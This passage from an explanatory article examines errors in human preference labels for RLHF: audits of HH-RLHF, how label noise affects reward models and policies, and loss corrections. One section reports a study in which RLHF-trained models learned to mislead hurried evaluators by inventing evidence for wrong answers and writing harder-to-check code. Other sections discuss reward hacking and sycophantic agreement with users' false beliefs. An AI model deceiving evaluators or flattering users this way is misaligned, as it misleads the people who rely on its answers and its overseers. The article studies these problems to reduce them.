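The three datasets with low figures include ratings of individual responses, which are much easier to predict from a single response. Because of the low figures, Pan and colleagues treated these datasets as reliable ground truth in their experiments. That goes too far, because a predictor can learn the labelers' shared mistakes. If most labelers overrate long answers, the predictor will learn to do the same and flag the labels of the few who don't.

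Other flagging methods compare the two responses directly, which avoids the first problem. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes several. One trains eight reward models on the dataset and averages the gap between their scores for the two responses in each comparison. Another uses six public reward models and flags a label if more than half of them, or all of them in a stricter version, score the rejected response higher. The number of flags therefore depends on the voting rule as well as on the data.

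Reward models also tend to be confident about which response is better when people have no clear preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested one of the best public reward models of its time on MultiPref pairs that most labelers had called a tie. On average, it gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where the labelers agreed on a winner. If a labeler had to choose between two tied responses and picked the one the model scored lower, a confident reward model would flag a reasonable label.

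### What happens when someone judges the labels again

The most direct check is to have another judge look at the comparison and decide whether the label was wrong. Small human checks of HH-RLHF can measure something else. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) had three people review 50 examples from a filtered part of the dataset and found that over 40% of the chosen answers were inaccurate. The rejected answers may have been worse, so this figure is not an error rate for the labels, although it is sometimes quoted as one.

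Larger checks use AI. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) had GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF four times over to identify ambiguous comparisons, and published a cleaned version for testing reward models. The most thorough audit so far is the one by Song and colleagues at Google, who covered the 160,800 training comparisons and the 8,552 test comparisons. Asking a frontier model about every one would have been expensive, so they first looked for labels that clashed with those on similar conversations:

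1. For each comparison, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
2. They showed a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model the conversation and both responses, and recorded the probability it gave to the labeler's choice.
3. They repeated this 15 times, each time showing the model one of the similar comparisons and its label first.
4. They averaged the changes in (log) probability, adjusted the result for what was normal among similar comparisons, and selected the most extreme 5% in either direction.

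A sharp fall in probability means that labels on similar conversations point the other way. A sharp rise usually means that the model found the label very unlikely to begin with. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then received each selected comparison together with the similar one that contradicted it most, and decided whether either label was objectively wrong. Its instructions told it not to count toss-ups or matters of taste. The researchers put randomly chosen comparisons through the same procedure. Gemini found this share of labels to be wrong:

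| Comparisons | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Selected as suspicious | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Chosen at random | 14.9% | 18.4% |

In a separate random sample of 350 training comparisons, the share was 19.7%. The errors included dangerous advice, invented facts, pointless refusals and answers that broke off mid-sentence.

The random samples give the best available estimate of HH-RLHF's error rate, because nobody selected them for looking wrong. But they rely on the verdicts of one AI model, Gemini. To see how much that matters, the researchers had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judge the suspicious test comparisons too. Each pair of models agreed on 60% to 68% of them, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini found an error in 38% of the cases, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. At those rates, models judging independently would agree about 55% of the time, so kappa,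 which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for each pair. On these difficult cases, the AI judges agreed with one another about as poorly as the people whose labels they were checking.

The arbitrator may also have applied a different standard from the labelers. Anthropic asked its workers to pick the more helpful and honest response in ordinary conversations, while the instructions given to Gemini gave harmlessness higher priority. A label that followed Anthropic's instructions could therefore violate Gemini's. In other cases the labeler may have lacked the knowledge to choose well and would give the same label even with more time. Gemini's arbitration would count both kinds of label as errors, although neither is a labeling error in the strict sense.

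### How confirmed errors behave in training

Song and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on the original data with DPO and tracked its loss. After 100 steps, the loss was about the same on labels that Gemini had found wrong as on clean ones, but by step 200 the losses had diverged. At step 1,200, near the end of training, the average loss was 0.54 on clean comparisons and 0.95 on confirmed errors, worse than the 0.69 that a model with no preference would get. The model favored the labeled response in 71% of the clean comparisons but only 41% of the confirmed errors, even though it had trained on those labels.

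The reason is that the other comparisons outweighed the mislabeled ones. After 100 steps, moving the model in the direction of its next update would have increased the loss on 57% of the confirmed errors, compared with 37% of clean comparisons. The researchers had chosen the suspicious labels because this same model gave them a low probability, which could have biased the result. But the result was similar for 245 errors that Gemini found among randomly chosen comparisons, on which the model's accuracy was 45%.

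This confirms that the labels Gemini picked out conflict with the rest of the dataset, but not that they are wrong. If one labeler in ten sincerely preferred blunt answers, their labels would also conflict with the majority's, and the model would fail to learn them.

Repairing the labels helped only a little. In the training set, the researchers reversed 2,890 labels, deleted 974 comparisons in which they judged both labels wrong, and retrained the model from scratch. Its accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. Deleting all the suspicious comparisons instead, including the more than half that Gemini had classified as correctly labeled, raised it to 68.79%.

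A single training run can gain half a point by luck, so the researchers also trained five models on the repaired data and five on the original data, all starting from the same partly trained model. On 142 test comparisons whose labels the researchers had reversed, the models trained on the repaired data scored 3.6 points higher, and each beat every model trained on the original data. Across the whole corrected test set, the gain was 0.15 points, no more than the usual variation between runs.

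One would expect a small gain even if the errors are real. If 15% to 20% of the training labels are wrong, that is 24,000 to 32,000 labels, and the audit dealt with fewer than 4,000 of them. Even without any repair, the model had also learned to predict the opposite of most of the labels the audit dealt with.

### The range the evidence supports

Gemini's verdicts suggest that 15% to 20% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, but the figure is much lower if several AI judges must agree. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, at least two of the three judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. If the 18.4% error rate found in randomly chosen comparisons fell in the same proportions, it would be about 11% with at least two judges and 4% with all three. A range of 4% to 20% therefore seems defensible. The 25% implied by Anthropic's agreement rate is probably too high, because it counts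 every difference in taste as a mistake. The two figures near 40% don't measure wrong choices.

HH-RLHF is also old, and Anthropic didn't select its workers for the accuracy of their labels, so newer datasets may well have fewer wrong labels. The 5% to 6% of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pairs in which labelers disagreed over a response containing a mistake is consistent with this, though it is a different measure. There are no comparable public figures for the data used to train commercial models.

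None of these studies returned comparisons to the people who had labeled them. A developer could give labelers 500 of their own comparisons again, with more time and the means to check facts, and count how often they changed their minds. If the true rate was 15%, 500 comparisons would be enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. Labelers would need a "no preference" option, because otherwise those who had no preference and guessed differently the second time would be counted as having made an error.

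### What errors in the test set do to reported accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the labeled response higher. Wrong labels in the test set distort this. Suppose the model favors the better response in a share a of the comparisons, a share ε of the test labels are wrong, and the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelers'. Then

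reported accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

If 18% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 82%. A reported accuracy of 69%, typical for HH-RLHF, would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 71% if only 4% of the labels were wrong. Label errors also make reward models harder to tell apart. With 18% of the labels wrong, a true difference of five points in accuracy is measured as 3.2 points.

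If the reward model makes the same mistakes as the labelers, its measured accuracy will be too high instead of too low. A model that has learned to overrate long answers is marked correct whenever a labeler overrated one too. In the extreme case, a model that agreed with every wrong label and scored 69% would favor the better response only 51% of the time.

In the Google audit, the first effect was stronger. In 69% of the 142 test pairs with reversed labels, the model trained on uncleaned data favored the response that Gemini judged better, and the original labels counted this as an error. Correcting the confirmed errors in the test set raised the model's reported accuracy only from 68.45% to 69.18%, because the researchers corrected or removed fewer than 200 of the nearly 1,600 labels that would be wrong if the random sample is representative.

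Steady accuracy also doesn't show that the training labels are clean. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the labels on a random share of HH-RLHF's training comparisons. With 30% swapped, on top of any existing errors, one reward model was still more than 61% accurate. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses was far more sensitive, falling by half with only 16% swapped.

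## Why do labelers make mistakes, and how do these affect the reward model?

The harm that wrong labels do depends on why labelers got them wrong, so a developer can't judge it from the error rate alone. More data will largely make up for mistakes that have nothing to do with the content of the responses. But if the mistakes tend to favor one kind of response, more data only strengthens the reward model's bias toward that kind.

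### Too little time and too little reason to use it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people tasks with known answers and counted their mistakes. In one task, each person saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, people chose the wrong answer 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

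In the other task, engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. They were wrong 31% of the time, so relevant training did not prevent mistakes when time was short.

Labelers who are paid a fixed sum per label have a reason to hurry, since working twice as fast doubles their hourly income. Wen and colleagues tried to reward care by paying $3 for a correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one. A labeler with a 43% error rate would earn an average of $2.36 per judgment, only 11 cents more than by guessing.

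Labelers also save time by reading selectively. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow what people read before choosing between two responses, and found that they tended to skip the later part of a response, especially one they went on to reject. Skipping the rest is sensible if the opening is already bad enough to reject the response, but labelers can also miss a false statement near the end of the response they choose.

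The evidence on fatigue is thinner. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in several batches. Their runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels at first and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, which means the chance that a label repeated the previous one rose from about 30% to about 45%. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two of the three had the most long runs. Those two may have been labeling without much thought, though a series of similar texts would have produced the same pattern.

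*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of preference labels declined over long sessions, but less with a new labeling format than with a plain choice. Only five people used each format, so the smaller decline may be due to who was in each group.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that strain could also change what labelers prefer. For example, labelers who spend part of their week reviewing disturbing material might come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional support. If their colleagues work under the same conditions and shift in the same way, they will still agree with one another, so measuring agreement will not reveal the change. There is no data yet to support this hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from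 people who compare responses.

### What labelers don't know or don't notice

A labeler who did not write the prompt has to guess what the user wanted. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people recruited online agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and researchers. One likely reason is that Anthropic's workers had held the conversations themselves and knew what they wanted.

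Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that people who label responses to their own prompts are more likely to reward false answers, because someone whose question rests on a misconception will tend to like the response that shares it. They have not tested this.

When instructions are unclear, labelers interpret them differently, as the crowdworkers in the *Safe RLHF* project probably did when asked for one overall preference.

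Asking labelers to explain their choices may not expose mistakes. Four times each, participants in *Aligning to Illusions* saw a response they had rejected, were told they had selected it, and had to justify the choice. They noticed the switch in only 9% of 200 cases. One person had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but then praised the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment suggests that someone who clicks on the wrong response by accident may go on to defend it. It doesn't measure how often people choose wrongly, because the page showed only one response and participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked.

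Some workers use a chatbot to do the task. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers on a summarization task on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. Writing a summary takes more effort than choosing between two responses, so the rate for comparisons could be quite different. When workers do let a chatbot choose, the developer is paying for human labels that actually reflect an AI judge's preferences. These can be worse in some respects. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that AI judges chose the more flattering of two responses roughly 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people did so about half the time.

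Mistakes can also enter after labeling. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. No one noticed it for months, even though correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

### How random errors shrink the reward gap

If each label has a probability e of recording the opposite of the labeler's considered choice, a true share p becomes

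recorded share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

This can be rearranged as

recorded share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Random errors therefore move every share toward an even split by the same proportion. With e = 0.2, the distance from one half shrinks to 60% of what it was, which is why the 90% share in the example at the start became 74% and the reward gap fell from 2.20 to 1.05. The order stays the same as long as e is below one half. When e reaches one half, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the labels are pure noise and nothing can be learned from them.

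Labeling errors shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With e = 0.2, the gap for a 60/40 split falls from 0.41 to 0.24, a loss of about two fifths, while the gap for a 90/10 split falls by more than half. Without errors, a unanimous preference could push the gap up without limit, but at this error rate the gap stops at ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, confirmed this ceiling in a simulation with a single pair of responses, where the reward model's predicted probability settled at 1 − e. The smaller gaps could matter when a developer adds the reward model's score to other signals, because a rule that everybody agrees on may no longer outweigh them.

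Random errors also make weak preferences harder to detect. If people are evenly divided, the recorded share among n labels will typically differ from one half by 0.5/√n. Suppose the developer wants the recorded share to differ from one half by twice that amount when the true share is 55%. With perfect labels, this takes 400 comparisons. At an error rate e of 20%, the recorded share is only 53%, and it takes 1,111. In general, errors multiply the number of comparisons needed for near-ties by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. Clear preferences still take few comparisons to detect. By the same standard, a true share of 90% takes about 17 at an error rate of 20%.

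### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

Researchers test how label errors affect reward models by adding errors to existing data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared reward models trained on noiseless labels with others trained on labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. Of the 300,000 randomly drawn labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. As the amount of data grew, performance followed the same trend in both cases, though slightly less closely with the noisy labels. The paper's hypothesis is that more comparisons are needed before the errors average out.

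Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets. They concluded that the datasets were extremely robust to errors because their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. This measure understates the damage, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. In the worst case, a Llama model trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% of its peak accuracy. If that peak were 70%, its accuracy would fall to 55%.

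As expected from the arithmetic, the reward models' probabilities moved toward 50% as labeling errors increased. This sometimes made them better calibrated: their probabilities came closer to how often the models were right. On UltraFeedback, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. When *Aligning to Illusions* reversed 10% of HH-RLHF's training labels, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but its preference changed on 11% of pairs. Apparently, many of these changes brought the model into agreement with the test labels and offset the changes that did the opposite. A model with 2 billion parameters was less sensitive to reversed labels than one with 86 million. Halving its average reward gap took reversing 33% of the labels,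 about twice as many as for the smaller model.

Replacing labels at random is a milder test than reversing them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Performance was unaffected when 25% of the labels were random, and the models still learned something useful at 50%. But only three of the seven levels favor the wrong response, so replacing half of the labels at random reverses about 21% of them. The paper was also testing its own training method, so the result may not hold for the standard loss.

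The effect of label errors on the policy matters more than their effect on reward-model accuracy. In the Google study *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of responses from a smaller language model, and treated these labels as correct. They then added errors at rates of up to 50% and trained the smaller model on the labels with DPO. Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of errors reduced the policy's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the policy beat the starting model more than half the time.

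This acceleration fits the calculation that near-ties need about 6 times as many comparisons when 30% of labels are wrong as when none are, and 100 times as many when 45% are wrong.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with two newer, small language models. They used conversations from HH-RLHF and summaries of Reddit posts, and reversed 20% or 40% of the labels on top of any existing errors. In one version, a reward model picked the best of 20 responses from the starting model. In the other, they trained the policy with DPO. GPT-5 then compared the results with the starting model's usual responses. These are the win rates for the standard methods:

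| Model and data | Reward model, none reversed | 20% | 40% | DPO, none reversed | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen, conversations | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

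On average, reversing 20% of the labels lowered performance by 4 points with a reward model and 7 with DPO. Reversing another 20% lowered it by another 10 points with either method. In one case, the response the reward model picked was worse than the usual response more often than it was better.

The harm from labeling mistakes can depend on which labels are wrong, as well as how many. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed the labels on either the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners or the 30% that were closest. Reversing the clear ones did little damage to the reward model, but reversing the close ones nearly destroyed what it had learned. This is worrying because labelers presumably make more mistakes when two responses are close.

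Gao and colleagues, however, found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than errors spread evenly. The two studies' results may differ because of the error rate among the close pairs. In Gao's study it approached 50% but never exceeded it, so the reward model could still learn the right order, whereas in *Aligning to Illusions* it was 100%. Real labelers' error rate on close pairs is probably nearer to that in Gao's study, unless something consistently draws them to the worse response.

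Noisy labels may also encourage a reward model to rely on superficial features. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, which left the labels with no information. Noisy labels may also contribute to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what people want. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute it to these labels combined with neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts.

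### Why more data doesn't correct systematic errors

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of labelers would, on reflection, prefer a response that corrects it. Some of them choose a response that agrees with the user because it sounds kinder, so corrections receive only 45% of the labels. With 100 labels, the recorded share would typically fall between 35% and 55%, so the developer can't tell which response people prefer. With 10,000 labels, it will almost certainly be between 44% and 46%, and the reward model will reliably score agreement 0.20 higher than correction.

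Some consistent errors do little harm. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one step on the seven-level scale, and their reward model did about as well as before, because their method learns the boundaries between levels from the data. So a labeler who habitually says "slightly better" instead of "better" need not cause much trouble. Errors that depend on features of the responses, such as length, are more dangerous. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated such errors, and DPO's accuracy fell rapidly as their number increased.

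Training the policy then amplifies the error. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much, by dividing the possible responses to a prompt into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. In the notation used here, the best possible policy has

odds of agreeing = starting odds × M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of e^(reward/β) over the starting model's responses of each kind. If every agreeing response scores 0.20 higher than every correction and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. A model that agreed with the false belief 10% of the time would then agree 45% of the time.

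A few overrated responses can have the same effect even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreeing responses then score 0.4 lower on average. With β = 0.1, however, the odds of agreeing still grow about fifteenfold, because the policy shifts toward the few responses that score highest. A test that compares only average scores would not detect this.

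### Length, lists and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied which features reward models overvalue by testing four models trained on the same public collection of comparisons. They used a language model to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly liked the lists too, since the models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of those cases. The models disagreed with the majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

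The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

Even a slight lean like the one toward jargon can produce a consistent preference in a reward model. If the model learned the 54.4% figure exactly and two responses differed only in jargon, it would give the one with jargon a reward 0.18 higher. It would therefore rank that response higher every time, although people would choose it only slightly more than half the time.

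This can happen even if the labelers made no mistakes. They may have chosen technical answers slightly more often because those answers were also more complete. When people compared pairs that differed mainly in one feature, they slightly disfavored the exaggerated version on average (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36). The labelers may have judged most training comparisons correctly, and the reward model may then have learned to reward jargon instead of completeness. Rechecking individual labels would not remove this kind of bias.

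### Do labelers reward flattery?

People often blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, on labelers who enjoy agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which labelers were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. However, a response that agrees with the user is often correct, because users are often right.

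In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate the two cases. They examined conversations in which the user had made a claim, drawn from HH-RLHF, Meta's own Community Alignment dataset, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on responses from two models. An AI judge assessed whether the claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The judge matched human verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate about 92% of the time.

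| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Community Alignment's many ties don't fully explain its small gap. When ties are excluded, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 52% of cases, compared with 59% in the other two datasets.

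Much of the preference for agreement was justified. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap was 14.5% in HH-RLHF, 14.2% in Chatbot Arena and 4.1% in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was 3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment, but 23.4% in Chatbot Arena. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so chance could easily move a gap by seven points. Even so, the Chatbot Arena figure suggests that people sometimes reward agreement even when the user's claim is invalid.

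Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by preferring agreement. That seems fair for the labels, but even a small preference for agreement can have a large effect on the policy. If a reward model learned from HH-RLHF only that agreement tends to win, it would score the more agreeable response about 0.35 higher. With β = 0.1, that would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 35, whether or not the user was right. To avoid this, the reward model has to detect when a claim is false.

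Public reward models often score a response that agrees with a user's mistake above one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a wrong guess from the user or the user's objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several responses from another language model. As the number of responses grew, it picked agreeing ones more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts.

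These results don't show that labelers caused the problem, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer may give a higher score to the wrong one, whichever answer the labelers preferred.

### When training makes mistakes harder to spot

RLHF itself can also change labelers' error rates. Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about passages and one to write programs, and then had people judge the results under the same time limits as before. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of the same task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in the pilot.

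| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one case, the evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing. The question-answering models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

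These models are very old, and people with more time would probably have caught more of the mistakes. But hurried training labels can't explain the result in the first row, because the people whose judgments trained that reward model had no time limit. Shapira and colleagues later offered a general explanation, which is that training will make convincing but wrong answers more common if they are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards.

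So a developer who collects labels in rounds can't assume that the error rate from the first round will hold in later ones. If the error rates for the programs applied to comparisons, a near-tie would need about 7 times as many labels before training as it would with perfect labelers, and about 135 times as many after training. These figures hold only if the errors are random, but these errors favored the policy's wrong answers, so collecting more of the same labels would not correct them.

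## How can labeling errors be reduced?

Developers can prevent errors while they collect labels, or deal with them afterwards by changing the loss or repairing the data. During collection they can still ask the labeler about a label, but once they have only the labels, they have to use other labels or another model to infer which ones are wrong.

### Preventing errors during collection

Labeling projects usually begin with practice tasks and a test. A short test stops most people who guess, but it also turns away many who would do acceptable work. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, while someone who errs on 20% of comparisons fails 32% of the time. Hidden test questions during the job can catch labelers who become careless later. These questions mostly detect inattention, so a developer worried that labelers favor longer responses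 should include pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

Pilot tasks can improve the instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle images and text, researchers ran several pilots and then told labelers to concentrate on major errors and omissions, which makes the labels depend less on personal taste. They hired specialists through Surge AI at $250 an hour. At that rate, a six-minute comparison costs $25, so specialists are easier to justify for a small test set than for hundreds of thousands of training labels.

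Letting labelers mark ties can also reduce errors. Anthropic's early interface had no option for a tie. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who reviewed 100 random comparisons from HH-RLHF called 18 of them ties. Forcing a choice on such pairs produces labels that are close to random. If labelers can mark a tie, the developer can drop the pair or train on both orders equally, which moves the rewards for the two responses closer together.

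When both answers are wrong, a comparison can still reward the better one. A "both bad" option lets labelers reject both. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), labelers chose the better of two descriptions of a sound or wrote a correction. This yielded 4,424 ordinary preferences and 880 cases in which both descriptions failed.

If annotators rate how much better one response is than the other, their ratings show which pairs are close, and most mistakes probably occur on those pairs. However, people use rating scales differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. These labels can also be wrong, and the paper's simulations assume that they are least reliable when the two preferences are about equally strong.

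Written reasons help a reviewer notice that a labeler misread the request. They are weaker evidence that the choice was right, because people readily defend choices they never made, as the experiment with switched responses showed. Reasons may be more useful for distinguishing between the different standards behind labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and AI labeling, found that AI labels improved when the AI labeler also received a description of what the preference was based on.

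Giving labelers a search engine or a way to run code should reduce factual errors, if they have time to use it. The students who judged programs under a time limit could run any tests they wanted, but they ran few and still made many mistakes.

### Three labelers or three comparisons?

Suppose three people label the same comparison. All three would choose the same response on reflection, and each independently errs 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

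3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If labelers each err independently on 20% of comparisons, taking the majority vote of three lowers the error rate to 10.4%, at three times the cost. A developer can get the same verdicts with an average of 2.32 labels per comparison by asking the third person only when the first two disagree, which happens 32% of the time.

The money could instead buy new comparisons. Since random errors multiply the number of comparisons needed to detect a weak preference by 1/(1 − 2e)², we can convert each plan into an equivalent number of comparisons without errors:

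| Use of 3,000 labels | Comparisons | Error rate | Worth, in error-free comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 3,000 | 20% | 1,080 |
| Three labels each | 1,000 | 10.4% | 627 |
| A third label only after disagreement | 1,293 | 10.4% | 811 |

For a given number of labels, it is better to label new comparisons once each than to label fewer comparisons three times each, at any error rate below one half. A comparison decided by a majority of three labels is worth at most 2.25 comparisons labeled once, but it requires three times as many labels.

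This calculation ignores the cost of producing the comparison. In this example, three labels per comparison are the better purchase if a specialist must first write a long conversation that costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one label. Repeated labels are also useful in a test set. A perfect reward model would score 80% on a test with one label per comparison and 90% with three.

A developer who collects several labels for each comparison can also train on the share of votes instead of the majority choice. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) does this, so a response that 70% of labelers prefer has a target of 0.7 instead of 1. This avoids overstating the preference when labelers sincerely disagree, as majority voting does.

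Voting works because independent labelers rarely make a mistake on the same pair, so it doesn't correct errors they share. If all three labelers hold the same misconception, they unanimously choose the wrong answer. Voting can even amplify a weaker shared bias. In the earlier example, 60% of people would, on reflection, prefer a response that corrects a user's false belief, but it gets only 45% of the labels. Taking the majority of three labels lowers its share to 42.5% and raises the reward gap in favor of agreeing with the user from 0.20 to 0.30.

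### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the training loss can allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out how. Write L(A, B) for the usual loss when the data records A as chosen and B as rejected:

L(A, B) = −ln σ(r(A) − r(B))

We want a corrected loss, C, whose average over the random errors equals the loss on the correct label. Suppose A is the correct choice. The data records A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so we need

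(1 − e)C(A, B) + eC(B, A) = L(A, B)

If B is the correct choice, the same reasoning gives

(1 − e)C(B, A) + eC(A, B) = L(B, A)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. The terms in C(B, A) cancel. What remains on the left is C(A, B) multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Therefore

C(chosen, rejected) = ((1 − e)L(chosen, rejected) − eL(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2e)

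With many labels on a pair, this loss is lowest when the reward model predicts

(recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example where 90% of people would choose A, errors reduce its share to 74%. With e = 0.2, the formula gives 0.54/0.6 = 90%, and the reward gap rises from 1.05 back to 2.20. The correction cannot restore lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that their method still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as training on error-free labels.

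They tested it by training GPT-2, a very old language model, to complete film reviews positively. They used 10,000 comparisons, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and scored the results from 0 to 1 with a sentiment classifier:

| Training method | No labels reversed | Standard loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

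These errors had exactly the form that the correction assumes. On HH-RLHF, where nobody knows the true error rate, the researchers tried values of e from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. The corrected loss raised a Llama 2 model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for standard DPO. The gain over standard DPO was useful but much smaller than in the artificial test.

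### What happens when the error rate is wrong

In the example with a true share of 90% and a true error rate of 20%, different guesses about e lead to these rewards:

| Assumed error rate | Share the reward model learns | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
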